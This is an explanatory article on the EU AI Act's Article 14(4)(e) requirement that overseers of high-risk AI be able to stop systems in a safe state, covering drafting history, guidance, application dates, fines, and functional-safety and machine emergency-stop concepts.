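# The stop button requirement for high-risk AI under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act

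## What does Article 14(4)(e) require, and of which systems?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and grades AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places light duties or none on most software. "High-risk" systems fall between these two groups and must meet a long list of design requirements. One of these, Article 14(4)(e), requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that lets it halt in a safe state.

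The Act does not define a safe state, give a method for reaching one, or set a time limit for halting the system. The rule is not yet binding, because in July 2026 the EU's legislators postponed it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

Suppose a software company sells a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. A supermarket chain buys it, and the head of personnel asks a recruiter to monitor its performance. The software company is the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The recruiter is the natural person to whom the deployer has assigned human oversight. The Act has no single word for this role,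 which can be called "overseer" for short.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists programs that sort CVs, score exams or assess people for loans, and the AI in robot-assisted surgery, as examples of high-risk AI. A system can fall into this category in two ways. First, it is high-risk if it is meant for a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, in fields such as employment, education, credit, policing, border control and the courts. There is an exception for systems that meet certain conditions and pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but the provider has to document that the exception applies. Second, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys, or a safety component of such a product, and the product has to undergo a conformity assessment by a third party.

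Much AI therefore falls outside the stop rule. A chatbot or coding assistant is covered only if its provider or someone else puts it to a high-risk use, and a separate chapter of the Act sets duties for the large general-purpose models behind such tools. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It could not have relied on Article 14 to do so, because the article does not apply yet and covers only high-risk systems. The legislators do seem to expect AI agents among the high-risk systems, though. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists agentic AI among the technologies for which outside assessors can register their competence.

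### Reading point (e) phrase by phrase

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including the risks of foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do. Points (a) to (c) cover understanding, which includes knowing the system's limits, staying alert to the human tendency to trust machines too readily, and interpreting the output correctly. Points (d) and (e) cover acting. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the text as of 27 July 2026 and labels passages that the Digital Omnibus changed. Article 14 has no such label.

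Under point (e), the overseer must be able to "intervene" in how the system runs or to "interrupt" it, either with a "stop" button or with "a similar procedure". The "or" seems to give the choice to the overseer, so the provider would have to supply a way to stop the system as well as a way to adjust it. The sentence describes what the overseer is able to do, and a customer who is able to pay by card or in cash can use either. Point (d) similarly lists "disregard, override or reverse", and it would be odd if the provider could pick one of those in advance and withhold the others.

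The Act defines neither "intervene" nor "interrupt". In ordinary usage, intervening leaves the system running, perhaps with a lower limit, a narrower task, or a human in charge of part of the process, while interrupting stops it at least for a while. "Interrupt" also suggests that the system may run again later, although point (e) sets no rules on when it may restart or who may order the restart.

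A physical button is not required, because Article 14(4)(e) puts "stop" in inverted commas and also allows a similar procedure. A command on a screen would do, and so might a written routine for cutting off the ranking program's access to the applications. It is less clear how much a procedure can differ from a button and still count as similar. A button takes one simple action, works quickly, and is within reach of the person who is worried. Writing to the provider's support desk and waiting a weekend for a reply has none of these features, and an authority could reasonably refuse to call it similar. Some of the arrangement may still lie outside the software, since paragraph 3 allows both measures that the provider builds in, where technically feasible, and measures that the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. In the supermarket's case, the deployer's measures could include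 a plan for sorting applications by hand once the program is off.

The procedure must also be one "that allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". This condition must apply to an actual button too, even though a very literal reading would attach it only to the "similar procedure", because the procedure is similar to the button in what it achieves. "Come to a halt" describes something that can take time, so the wording allows for a system that first finishes a step or hands over its task. The clause refers to halting the AI system, which may be only one part of a machine or business process that carries on around it.

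The nearest thing to a measure of "safe" is paragraph 2, which refers to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. By that measure, a state can be physically harmless and still not be safe. If the recruiter halts the ranking program and four hundred applications then go unread until the vacancy closes, nobody is physically hurt, but the applicants have lost their chance at the job. There may also be a discrimination problem if the unread applications come mostly from one group of people.

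### Stopping a system and overriding an output

Point (e) can easily be confused with point (d), which lets the overseer decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Suppose the program ranks a candidate near the bottom because her CV has an unusual layout. The recruiter reads the CV, disagrees and invites her anyway. He has overridden one output, and the program continues with the next application. Now suppose he notices that since the last update the program has ranked nearly every applicant over fifty near the bottom. Correcting these results one at a time would not solve the problem, because new ones keep arriving. He has to stop the ranking itself, which point (e) allows him to do. Recital 73 in the Act's preamble mentions a similar case, a system that does not perform as intended.

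The powers to stop a system and to override its output are both needed, because stopping a system doesn't reverse what it has already done. Candidates the program rejected last week stay rejected until someone reverses those results under point (d). Overriding, in turn, works well only where a human sees the output before it takes effect or can still reverse it afterwards. The stop therefore matters more the faster a system acts without waiting for a human. Article 14 provides the power to stop a system, but the duty to use that power is in Article 26, which obliges deployers to suspend a system in some cases.

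### "As appropriate and proportionate"

The provider must enable the overseer to do all five things listed in Article 14(4) "as appropriate and proportionate", and paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. This affects at least how elaborate the stop has to be. A program that ranks applications in a single overnight batch and then sits idle needs little more than a way to cancel the batch and block the next one. If the same program sends out rejection letters on its own, hour by hour, the stop has to halt the letters too. *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal article on proportionality in the Act, similarly proposes criteria for adjusting the high-risk requirements in general, including human oversight, to how severe and how uncertain the risks are.

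The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" can reasonably be read to excuse some providers from supplying any stop at all. It governs every item in the list, and EU legislation often uses "as appropriate" to mean "where appropriate", so an item that does not suit a given system would not apply to it. The opposing argument is that paragraph 1 requires effective oversight without that qualifier, and oversight is hard to call effective when the overseer can see a system going wrong but cannot stop it. Expense will seldom justify omitting a stop, since most software costs little to switch off.

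A provider could most plausibly be excused from including a stop if halting the system would itself hurt someone. Even then, "safe state" arguably means that the provider must design a halt that hurts no one, and that proportionality matters only if no such halt exists. No court has ruled on this yet. A provider that leaves out the stop will still have to justify the decision in the high-risk system's technical documentation, which must demonstrate compliance with all the requirements in that part of the Act.

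### Where the wording came from

The stop button entered EU policy in April 2019 through the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body appointed by the Commission. The guidelines end with a list of questions for developers. One question, about self-learning or autonomous systems, is whether the developer has provided a stop button or a procedure to safely abort an operation where needed. A follow-up question is whether the procedure aborts the whole process, aborts part of it, or passes control to a human. The eventual law is less precise and has no counterpart to this follow-up question.

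The Commission took up the idea in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* of February 2020, which listed the ability to intervene in real time and deactivate the system as one of several possible forms of human oversight. Its example was a driverless car with a stop button or procedure for when a human judges the driving unsafe. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, however, because the EU's vehicle-approval laws are listed in Section B of Annex I. The European Parliament and Council expect the sectoral laws for Section B products to include corresponding requirements later.

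The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act already included point (e), with intervention, interruption, the "stop" button and the similar procedure, but it did not mention a halt or a safe state. The introductory words also differed slightly. They made the overseer's abilities depend on what was appropriate to the circumstances and did not mention proportionality.

The requirement that the system come to a halt in a safe state came from the European Parliament, which adopted its negotiating position in June 2023. Parliament's version of point (e) also made an exception to the overseer's power where human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. Negotiators for Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the Commission reached agreement in December 2023. The text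 that became law in 2024 kept the safe state requirement but dropped the exception.

The drafting history does not show that the legislators considered the problem of harmful stops and decided that humans must be able to stop the system regardless. The negotiations took place behind closed doors, and the final Act gives no reason for omitting the exception. The negotiators may have dropped it because it was very wide. Almost any interruption harms a system's performance, at least in the sense that the system performs less, so a provider could have used the performance half of the exception to avoid the stop requirement nearly at will. The negotiators may also have thought that the other half had become superfluous, because the halt must end in a safe state and the whole paragraph now had a proportionality limit. Either explanation fits the text as well as the theory that they deliberately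 rejected an exception for harmful stops.

Parliament's exception would have let a provider leave out the stop by showing that human interference raises the risk. The Act as it stands does not include that exception. A provider that wants to leave out the stop has to explain first why it could not build one that leaves the system in a safe state, and then argue from the purpose in paragraph 2 and from proportionality.

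### What official guidance adds

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a guide to Article 14 in December 2025 as part of its regulatory sandbox, in which companies and authorities test compliance with the Act together. AESIA discusses point (e) only briefly, treating it as a further specification of point (d) that requires a mechanism for deactivating the system, an associated procedure, or both. The guide later covers how much autonomy a deployer should allow, from a human approving every action to a human reviewing actions afterwards. At every level, AESIA writes, the system must have a mechanism for its "immediate deactivation", without prejudice to a business continuity plan for restoring the process that the system supported. The provider's technical and user manuals should describe how the deployer can interrupt the system.

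This supports the view that every high-risk system needs a stop of some kind. But the guide does not address the difficult part of the requirement, because AESIA quotes the phrase "safe state" from the Act without explaining it. The word "immediate" is AESIA's own, and it fits poorly with a provision under which the system may "come to a halt". One of the guide's two running examples is a smart insulin pump. AESIA explains how a doctor should validate each dose that the pump's software proposes, but not what the pump should do for the patient after somebody deactivates the software. The guide is not binding, and AESIA announced from the outset that it would revise it after the Digital Omnibus.

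The Commission must by law issue guidelines on the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which include the stop button. It planned to issue them in 2026, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published them. On 19 May it published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements to later documents. That draft followed a missed deadline in February, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. In November the Commission published a draft questionnaire for deployers who must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, which is open for comment until January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template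 for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The guidelines would not settle what the Act means, since only the Court of Justice can interpret it with authority.

Technical standards could matter more in practice. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirement. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body has written at the Commission's request and that the EU has listed in its Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the Commission made its request in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. The standard relevant to point (e) is a draft, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency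 and human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reported that norms for testing compliance with human oversight requirements were also still being developed.

### When the rule applies, and to which products

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules in the Digital Omnibus. Their stated reasons included the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The stop requirement now takes effect as follows:

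| System | When point (e) applies |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring, exams and credit | from 2 December 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products under Section A, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | from 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
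| AI in Annex I products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft | not directly, only through the sector's own law |

The rule for existing systems depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the EU market. If our software company sells one copy of its ranking program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers for years without adding a stop. This exemption ends when the design changes significantly. That may happen soon if the company updates the program often. The exemption also has a fixed end date in 2030 for a public employment office that uses the program, but not for a private employer.

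The Digital Omnibus also changed which systems the rule covers. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the machinery law instead. It also changed the definition of a "safety component", which matters because AI often counts as high-risk because it is a safety component of a lift, a medical device or an electricity network. The old definition covered any component with a safety function but did not define that term. Now a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI that serves solely for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or similar purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify.

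Under a further paragraph, AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its stated purpose. This limits a provider's ability to avoid the requirement by describing its product modestly. For example, lift software that only decides which car to send to which floor, so as to shorten the wait, falls outside the definition. If a fault in the same program could also release the doors in front of an empty shaft, the program is a safety component and needs a stop from August 2028. The narrower definition therefore matters mainly for software whose faults cannot affect the dangerous parts of a product.

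Even for products that remain in Section A, Article 14 may not apply in full. The Digital Omnibus lets the Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply where a product law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights equally well or better, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this concerns, and Parliament or the Council can then block its decision within three months. Makers of medical devices, for example, therefore do not yet know whether the stop requirement will come from point (e) or from the device legislation. The Commission's power to limit these articles does not extend to Annex III systems, so our ranking program stays under Article 14.

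### Fines

A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market without the required stop breaches Article 16, which requires providers to ensure that their systems comply with Article 14, among other requirements. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The European Parliament and Council have extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business definition. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined at most €3 million. Member states write the detailed rules on penalties and may also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures.

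National authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, is responsible when the same company or group made both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions, including all Annex I products and critical infrastructure. The AI Office would normally handle a recruitment tool from one of the big model developers. It can fine a breach of any applicable provision directly, rather than through Article 16. If the company then ignores an order to correct the fault, the AI Office can add a periodic penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day the company fails to comply.

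## What counts as a safe state?

The AI Act does not define the "safe state" in Article 14(4)(e). *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified what a stop must preserve or when the system may run again.

A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, may close part of the gap. The German standards institute DIN published it in August 2026 as part 3 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* and took comments until 7 October. One clause is headed "Safe state transition". DIN says the draft is not specific to any sector, so the clause probably helps providers choose a safe state without naming one for particular products, such as lifts or loan software.

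For now the best guide is functional safety, the engineering of control and protection equipment that people rely on around dangerous machinery. The field has had a written definition of a safe state since the 1990s.

### Definitions from functional safety

The field's general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The final draft of its first edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved". The EUC is the "equipment under control", such as a boiler, a press or a train, and is defined as separate from the control system. If the computer that runs a boiler crashes, an engineer has to check the pressure to know whether the boiler is in a safe state, because a boiler can be safe or about to burst whether its computer is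 on or off.

This standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, where risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. A safe state can therefore still carry some risk. How much is tolerable depends on the context and "the current values of society".

The standard also ties a safe state to a particular danger. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) quotes the 2010 edition, under which a safety function achieves or maintains a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". For example, a lift stopped between two floors is in a safe state with respect to falling, but not with respect to a passenger having a heart attack inside.

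ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, defines a safe state as an operating mode of a vehicle system that "in case of a failure" carries no unreasonable level of risk. The EU-funded glossary CCAM Taxonomy reproduces this definition in *Safe state* (2025). In an example from the standard's vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), a system compares two temperature sensors, treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault, and switches to a safe state.

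This wording ties the safe state more closely to the electronics than IEC's does. Whether a state is safe still depends on what happens to people, because ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a car's electronics injure people mainly through what the car does. Switching off has no special status either, since any of the standard's example operating modes could be the safe one, including "system active" and "degraded operation" as well as "system off".

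The words "in case of a failure" make ISO's definition too narrow for Article 14. The recruiter in our earlier example might stop the ranking program because it turns out to discriminate, even though every part works as the developers built it. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, compared the automotive definitions, found them inconsistent, and proposed defining a safe state more generally as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. This definition fits the AI Act better because it applies whatever the reason for the stop. They also cite the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, who described a safe state as a condition of the controlled object and not of the computer system.

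### The minimal risk condition of automated cars

Engineers who work on automated driving often use the term "minimal risk condition" instead. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. This definition, too, describes the state of the vehicle, not of its computer.

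"Minimal" means the lowest risk still available, though, while "safe" means risk below some accepted limit. A car that has stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night may have reached that minimum and still be in serious danger. The draft of ISO 21448 equates the minimal risk condition with a safe state, whereas the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes the two. Stolte and colleagues agree with the technical report, because the risk in the condition a car ends up in may exceed the accepted level. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a paper on remotely driven vehicles, follows Stolte and colleagues.

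The definition of a safe state can also be circular. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, lets the minimal risk condition vary with the type and extent of the system's failure. A post by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objects that if the condition is whatever state the driving system can reach at the time, the system always reaches it. It proposes splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best the driving system can achieve given its own faults and limits. The *expected* condition is what it should achieve given the rest of the vehicle and the road, with no allowance for defects in the driving system itself.

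If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver, human or automated, could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. If the car instead hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder, it also stops in the lane. But the car is otherwise sound and the road is passable, so it could have reached the shoulder, and stopping there was the expected condition. The driving system has fallen short of that condition, even if nobody is to blame.

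Article 14 needs the same distinction. A provider could list program termination as the safe state in its technical documentation only because its software can do nothing else. That describes an attainable state. An authority should ask what state a well-designed system in the same setting could reach. Otherwise, the worst-designed products would have the easiest standard to meet.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

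In Stolte and colleagues' taxonomy, a system is fail-safe for a given combination of faults if it stops functioning and moves to a well-defined condition that keeps it in a safe state. Much industrial protection aims to do this. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on health and safety at work, describes a typical arrangement in which a sensor detects that a machine is running too fast or a chemical plant is too hot. The electronics then cut the power to the motor or open a valve to relieve the pressure. A self-checking device provides a second way to switch off if the protection electronics fail.

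Protection equipment of this kind is often designed to move to its safe state when it loses power or signal. In a gas burner, for example, a spring pushes the fuel valve shut and an electric current holds it open. Pressing the stop button interrupts the current, as does a cut cable, a blown fuse or a failed controller, and in each case the gas stops. If the valve needed current to close, a cut cable would disable the stop, and operators might not notice until they needed it. The drawback is that a loose wire can shut down a plant that is working normally.

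This arrangement works only if the process is safe when stopped. A pump that cools a hot reactor has to keep running, so losing power is itself a hazard. An aircraft cannot stop in flight either. Such systems have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working despite a fault, at least until they can reach a safe end state. Researchers disagree on how well a system must work to count as fail-operational. Stolte and colleagues require full normal performance and use "fail-degraded" for anything less, while Kopetz requires only a minimal level of service. Kopetz's definition is more useful for Article 14, where the main question is whether the function can end now or has to continue for a while.

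A part can be fail-safe without making the whole system safe. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car whose electronic steering uses two motors to turn the wheels. When motor A develops a fault, a mechanism stops it from applying force in either direction. That is a safe state for the motor, but whether the car is safe depends on motor B. If B can supply the full steering force alone, the steering is fail-operational. If B can supply only part of the force, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B can't supply enough, the car is in danger even though motor A did what its designers intended. Similarly, when AI software is part of a larger process, whether the process is safe after the software stops depends on the other parts.

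A design is also fail-safe only with respect to the faults that the designer had in mind. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Stolte and colleagues cite, regards a component as fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation. In the 1997 draft of IEC 61508, the IEC explains that the concept may be of value when the failure modes are well defined and the complexity is relatively low, but that it does not suit the full range of systems the standard covers. The second edition, IEC (2010), drops this explanation and still does not explicitly use the concept, but it allows designers to apply fail-safe principles if they also meet the standard's other requirements.

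Fail-safe design depends on well-defined failure modes, which are hard to establish for AI. An engineer can list most of the ways a burner valve fails, but nobody can do this for a program that learned to rank people from examples. It seems wiser to put the fail-safe part outside the AI, in something simple such as a relay, a spring or a check on whether the program still has permission to act.

### A simple formal account

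The definitions so far describe the state a system should be in after a stop, but they don't fully describe what keeps it in that state or what may happen before it gets there. Some notation helps with both.

Let *x* be the condition of the controlled process and its surroundings at a given moment. For a robot, that includes the arm's position and speed, what it is holding, and where people are standing. Let *H* be the set of hazardous conditions, meaning those with unacceptable risk. After the AI stops, the process keeps changing under the laws of physics, any fallback controller, and disturbances *w* that the designer should expect, such as somebody bumping into the arm. The next condition is *f*(*x*, *w*), which does not include the AI's commands because the AI no longer issues any.

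A set *S* of conditions is safe if it meets two requirements:

- No condition in *S* belongs to *H*.
- For every *x* in *S* and every expected disturbance *w*, the next condition *f*(*x*, *w*) is also in *S*.

The second requirement is that the process must not drift out of safety by itself. A stop from a starting condition *x*₀ is then safe if, under any expected disturbance, the process reaches *S* within a limited time and never enters *H* on the way. Real equipment can always break, so in practice "never" means that the probability of entering *H* is acceptably low.

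The account excludes further control by the AI but allows other kinds of control. This matters because, according to the IEC draft, some safe states exist only while something continuously controls the equipment, whether briefly or indefinitely. An aircraft that flies level on a basic autopilot after its AI route planner has stopped can be in such a state, at least while its fuel lasts. The autopilot is part of *f*, but it must not depend on the planner, or stopping the planner would also disable the autopilot that keeps the aircraft safe.

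Whether a stop is safe also depends on *x*₀, so the duty to provide a safe stop limits what the system may do in normal operation, before anyone presses the button. A delivery robot stopped on the pavement before a level crossing is in a safe state at once, but one stopped on the rails is not, even though the button works equally well in both places. To comply with point (e), the provider would have to keep the robot off the rails unless it can still clear them after someone presses the button, for instance by finishing the crossing before it halts.

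### A robot arm holding a load

Suppose a robot arm uses an electromagnet to hold a 20-kilogram steel casting 1.5 metres above a bench. A worker sees the arm moving towards the wrong place and presses a button that cuts all power. Brakes lock the joints, so the arm stops almost immediately. The electromagnet also loses power, and the casting falls, hitting the bench a little over half a second later at more than 5 metres per second.

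The end state is safe, with the arm locked and the casting lying still. But if the worker's hands were on the bench, the path to that state passed through *H*. If the casting had been a centimetre above an empty bench, the same button would have done no harm.

The engineer can change the gripper, the stop or both. Some magnetic grippers need power only to let go, so they hold on when the power fails, much as the spring closes the burner's valve. A suction cup may hold the casting for several minutes after the pump stops, but air leaks in and the casting eventually falls on its own. The robot looks safe while the casting hangs there but isn't, so the stop has to lower the casting onto the bench before cutting the power. Machinery standards classify stops by when the power goes off.

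Even one arm therefore needs several safe states:

| Situation when someone presses stop | Safe state |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the gripper | Joints locked, power off |
| Load in a gripper that needs power to let go | Joints locked, load hanging, power off |
| Load on a suction cup | Load resting on the bench, then power off |
| Arm pressing a person against the bench | Arm backed away, or free for people to push aside |

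Locking the joints protects people in the first three situations, but in the last it would keep the person trapped. The stop function therefore has to detect which situation applies, preferably with a simple sensor rather than the AI, because whoever pressed the button no longer trusts the AI.

Whether a state is safe depends on the surroundings as much as on the mode. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society suggests ranking the places where an automated car might stop, from an active traffic lane, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or the entrance of a hospital emergency department. The right place depends on the road and on who is in the car. For the smart insulin pump in Spain's guidance, the safe state depends on the patient. Pausing the insulin is sensible when blood sugar is dangerously low but dangerous when it is high, and a patient who makes no insulin cannot go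 without it for long in any case. "Pump off" is therefore at best a temporary safe state, and the pump may need to return to a basic dose that a doctor has approved.

### Can a halt be unsafe for fundamental rights?

The hazards so far have been physical, as in the engineering standards. ISO 26262 defines harm as injury to people. The 1997 draft of IEC 61508 counts damage to property or the environment only where it injures someone, while the 2010 wording that Fowler quotes counts such damage even where nobody is hurt. None of these definitions covers losing a job opportunity or a month's income, but Article 14(2) also protects fundamental rights.

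A welfare office might use an AI system that recalculates benefits every month and pays ten thousand households on the first. If a caseworker notices on the 28th that the system has been cutting payments to people with disabilities since its last update, and stops it, the records are intact, the server is idle and nobody is hurt at that point. But on the first, the ten thousand households receive no money, and some cannot pay their rent.

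The formal account works here if *H* includes households that have not received money they are entitled to by the day it is due. The stop has put no household in that position on the 28th, but by the first it has put all of them there, only because time has passed. The halted benefits system is safe only temporarily, like the suction cup before air leaks in.

In a better end state, ordinary payment software would repeat an earlier amount for each household while caseworkers decide new claims by hand. Last month's amount might already include the wrongful cuts, so the software should repeat the last payment made before the update. New applicants have no earlier payment, so the system, like the robot arm, would need another safe state for them, perhaps a provisional sum.

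Sometimes switching the system off is enough. If the same office uses another AI program to select households for fraud investigations, halting it does not affect their payments and only means fewer investigations for a while. "Off" is therefore a safe state for that program with respect to claimants' rights.

The structure of the engineering concept thus carries over quite well, but the measurement carries over less well. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick and how many people it would injure, but no comparable scale exists for weighing a missed payment against a discriminatory one. Rights can also conflict, for instance if repeating the old payments takes up staff time that new applicants need. This is a difference of degree, however, since IEC 61508 already makes tolerable risk depend on the values of society, and society has had more than a century to work out those values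 for boilers.

### The technical reading and the wider reading

Lawyers could read "safe state" as purely technical. The system would have to stop without injuring anyone, leaving a machine in a dangerous position, or leaving a record half written. Other provisions would govern what happens to the unpaid households.

There are good arguments for the technical reading of "safe state". It is an engineering term, and the legislators presumably knew that when they adopted it. Article 14(2) lists "health, safety or fundamental rights" separately, which suggests that "safe" in point (e) corresponds to safety and not to rights. Recital 73 refers to intervening "to avoid negative consequences or risks" and to stopping the system "if it does not perform as intended", so one could argue that stopping is meant for malfunctions and intervening for wider harms. Compliance is also easier to test under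 the technical reading, because a provider can check in its own laboratory whether the software shuts down cleanly, but not whether a welfare office has enough caseworkers to take over.

The structure of Article 14 supports the wider reading. In the text that the European Commission reproduces, paragraph 4 begins "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", so the stop serves the aims of paragraph 2, which include protecting fundamental rights. Point (e) also applies to all high-risk systems, and many of them, such as those for hiring, exams and credit, could hardly injure anyone by halting. If only physical and technical safety counted, almost any shutdown of such a system would satisfy the requirement, and the words "in a safe state" would add very little. Courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect.

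The engineering origin of the term also supports the technical reading less than it seems to. IEC 61508 applies "safe state" to the equipment under control, which it defines to include "other activities". Fowler argues that this definition can cover a flow of road traffic or of aircraft through a portion of airspace. By analogy, the equipment under the benefits system's control is the flow of payments. An engineer who declared the system safe because the server had shut down cleanly would be making the mistake Kopetz warned about.

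The wider reading seems better, although no court has decided the question. It need not make providers responsible for everything that goes wrong in a welfare office. Reversing cuts the system has already made, for example, falls under point (d). The provider can work out whose rights the halt itself would put at risk and how soon, then build the fallback into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For the benefits system, the instructions could state which earlier payment to repeat, who must start the repeat payments, and how many days before the first of the month they must do so.

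## What can be borrowed from emergency stops on machines?

The "stop" button in Article 14(4)(e) will remind most readers of the red button on a factory machine. Engineers have spent decades working out what that button should do, and their conclusions are in two international standards, ISO 13850 (the emergency stop function) and IEC 60204-1 (the electrical equipment of machines). They are also in EU machinery law, which makes the device compulsory on most machines.

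### From the button to the brakes

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the current edition of ISO 13850, defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action starts. Its purpose is to avert or reduce hazards to people, or damage to the machine or the work in progress. Suppose a packer sees a colleague's sleeve disappear between two rollers and hits the nearest mushroom-shaped button. A typical stop then works like this:

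1. The button pushes two electrical contacts apart. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of the standard, required rigid parts to do this, so that a broken spring could not keep the circuit closed.
2. The open circuit acts as a stop command to the safety-related part of the control system.
3. That part switches off the contactor (a heavy-duty switch) that feeds the motor. On a hydraulic machine it shuts a valve instead. It may also release a clutch or apply brakes.
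4. The button locks in the pressed position. The stop command lasts as long as the button stays there, and no start command works in the meantime.
5. Someone twists or pulls the button out again. The rollers still do not move until somebody also presses start.

If people have pressed several buttons, the first edition allows no restart until someone has reset them all. Some long conveyors have a pull rope instead of buttons. A break in the rope must normally trigger the stop too, on the same fail-safe principle as the spring that shuts a gas burner's valve.

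An emergency stop has priority over every other function of the machine, in every operating mode. But it must not disable other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. If the stop only locked the rollers, for example, the colleague's arm might stay trapped between them.

ISO 13850 also requires that the person at the button not have to consider what stopping will do. The packer has no time to work out whether the rollers will open or lock, so the designer must settle that in advance. The "safe state" in Article 14 is a similar requirement. The ISO standard also says that a stop must not create additional hazards, which would rule out the button that made our robot arm drop its casting. Equipment such as magnetic chucks may therefore have to keep working after a stop.

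An emergency stop does not make a machine safe to repair, because someone else could release the button and press start. A fitter who needs to climb inside should first isolate the power supply and padlock the switch.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1 sorts stops by what happens to the power supply to the actuators (the motors and cylinders that move the machine). The definitions below follow Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, and the first two examples come from NEN-Hub's *Emergency stop (E-stop)*.

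| Category | Power to the actuators | Example | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | A conveyor whose drive loses power the moment someone hits the button | Yes |
| 1 | On while the machine slows down, then off | A rotating shaft that needs controlled braking | Yes |
| 2 | On during the stop and afterwards | A robot arm that holds its position between two jobs | No |

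Category 0 is not always the fastest stop, because a heavy shaft without power can go on spinning for a long time, whereas a motor with power can brake it. But category 1 depends for a moment on the drive electronics, which may be what has failed. The manufacturer has to choose between the two in its risk assessment. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, an extract from the manual of an industrial robot controller, describes a controller that offers both and lets the user configure which one a safety input triggers.

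wenglor's *Stop Category* confirms that category 2 is not for emergencies. A machine in a category 2 stop stands still only because its controller keeps it still. The European Commission, in its guide to the old Machinery Directive, warns that a control failure could then start the machine unintentionally, so the control system has to monitor the standstill. The ban on category 2 does not mean that everything must lose power in an emergency. According to the same guide, some components may need power after the stop to keep parts from falling, and cooling or dust extraction may have to continue.

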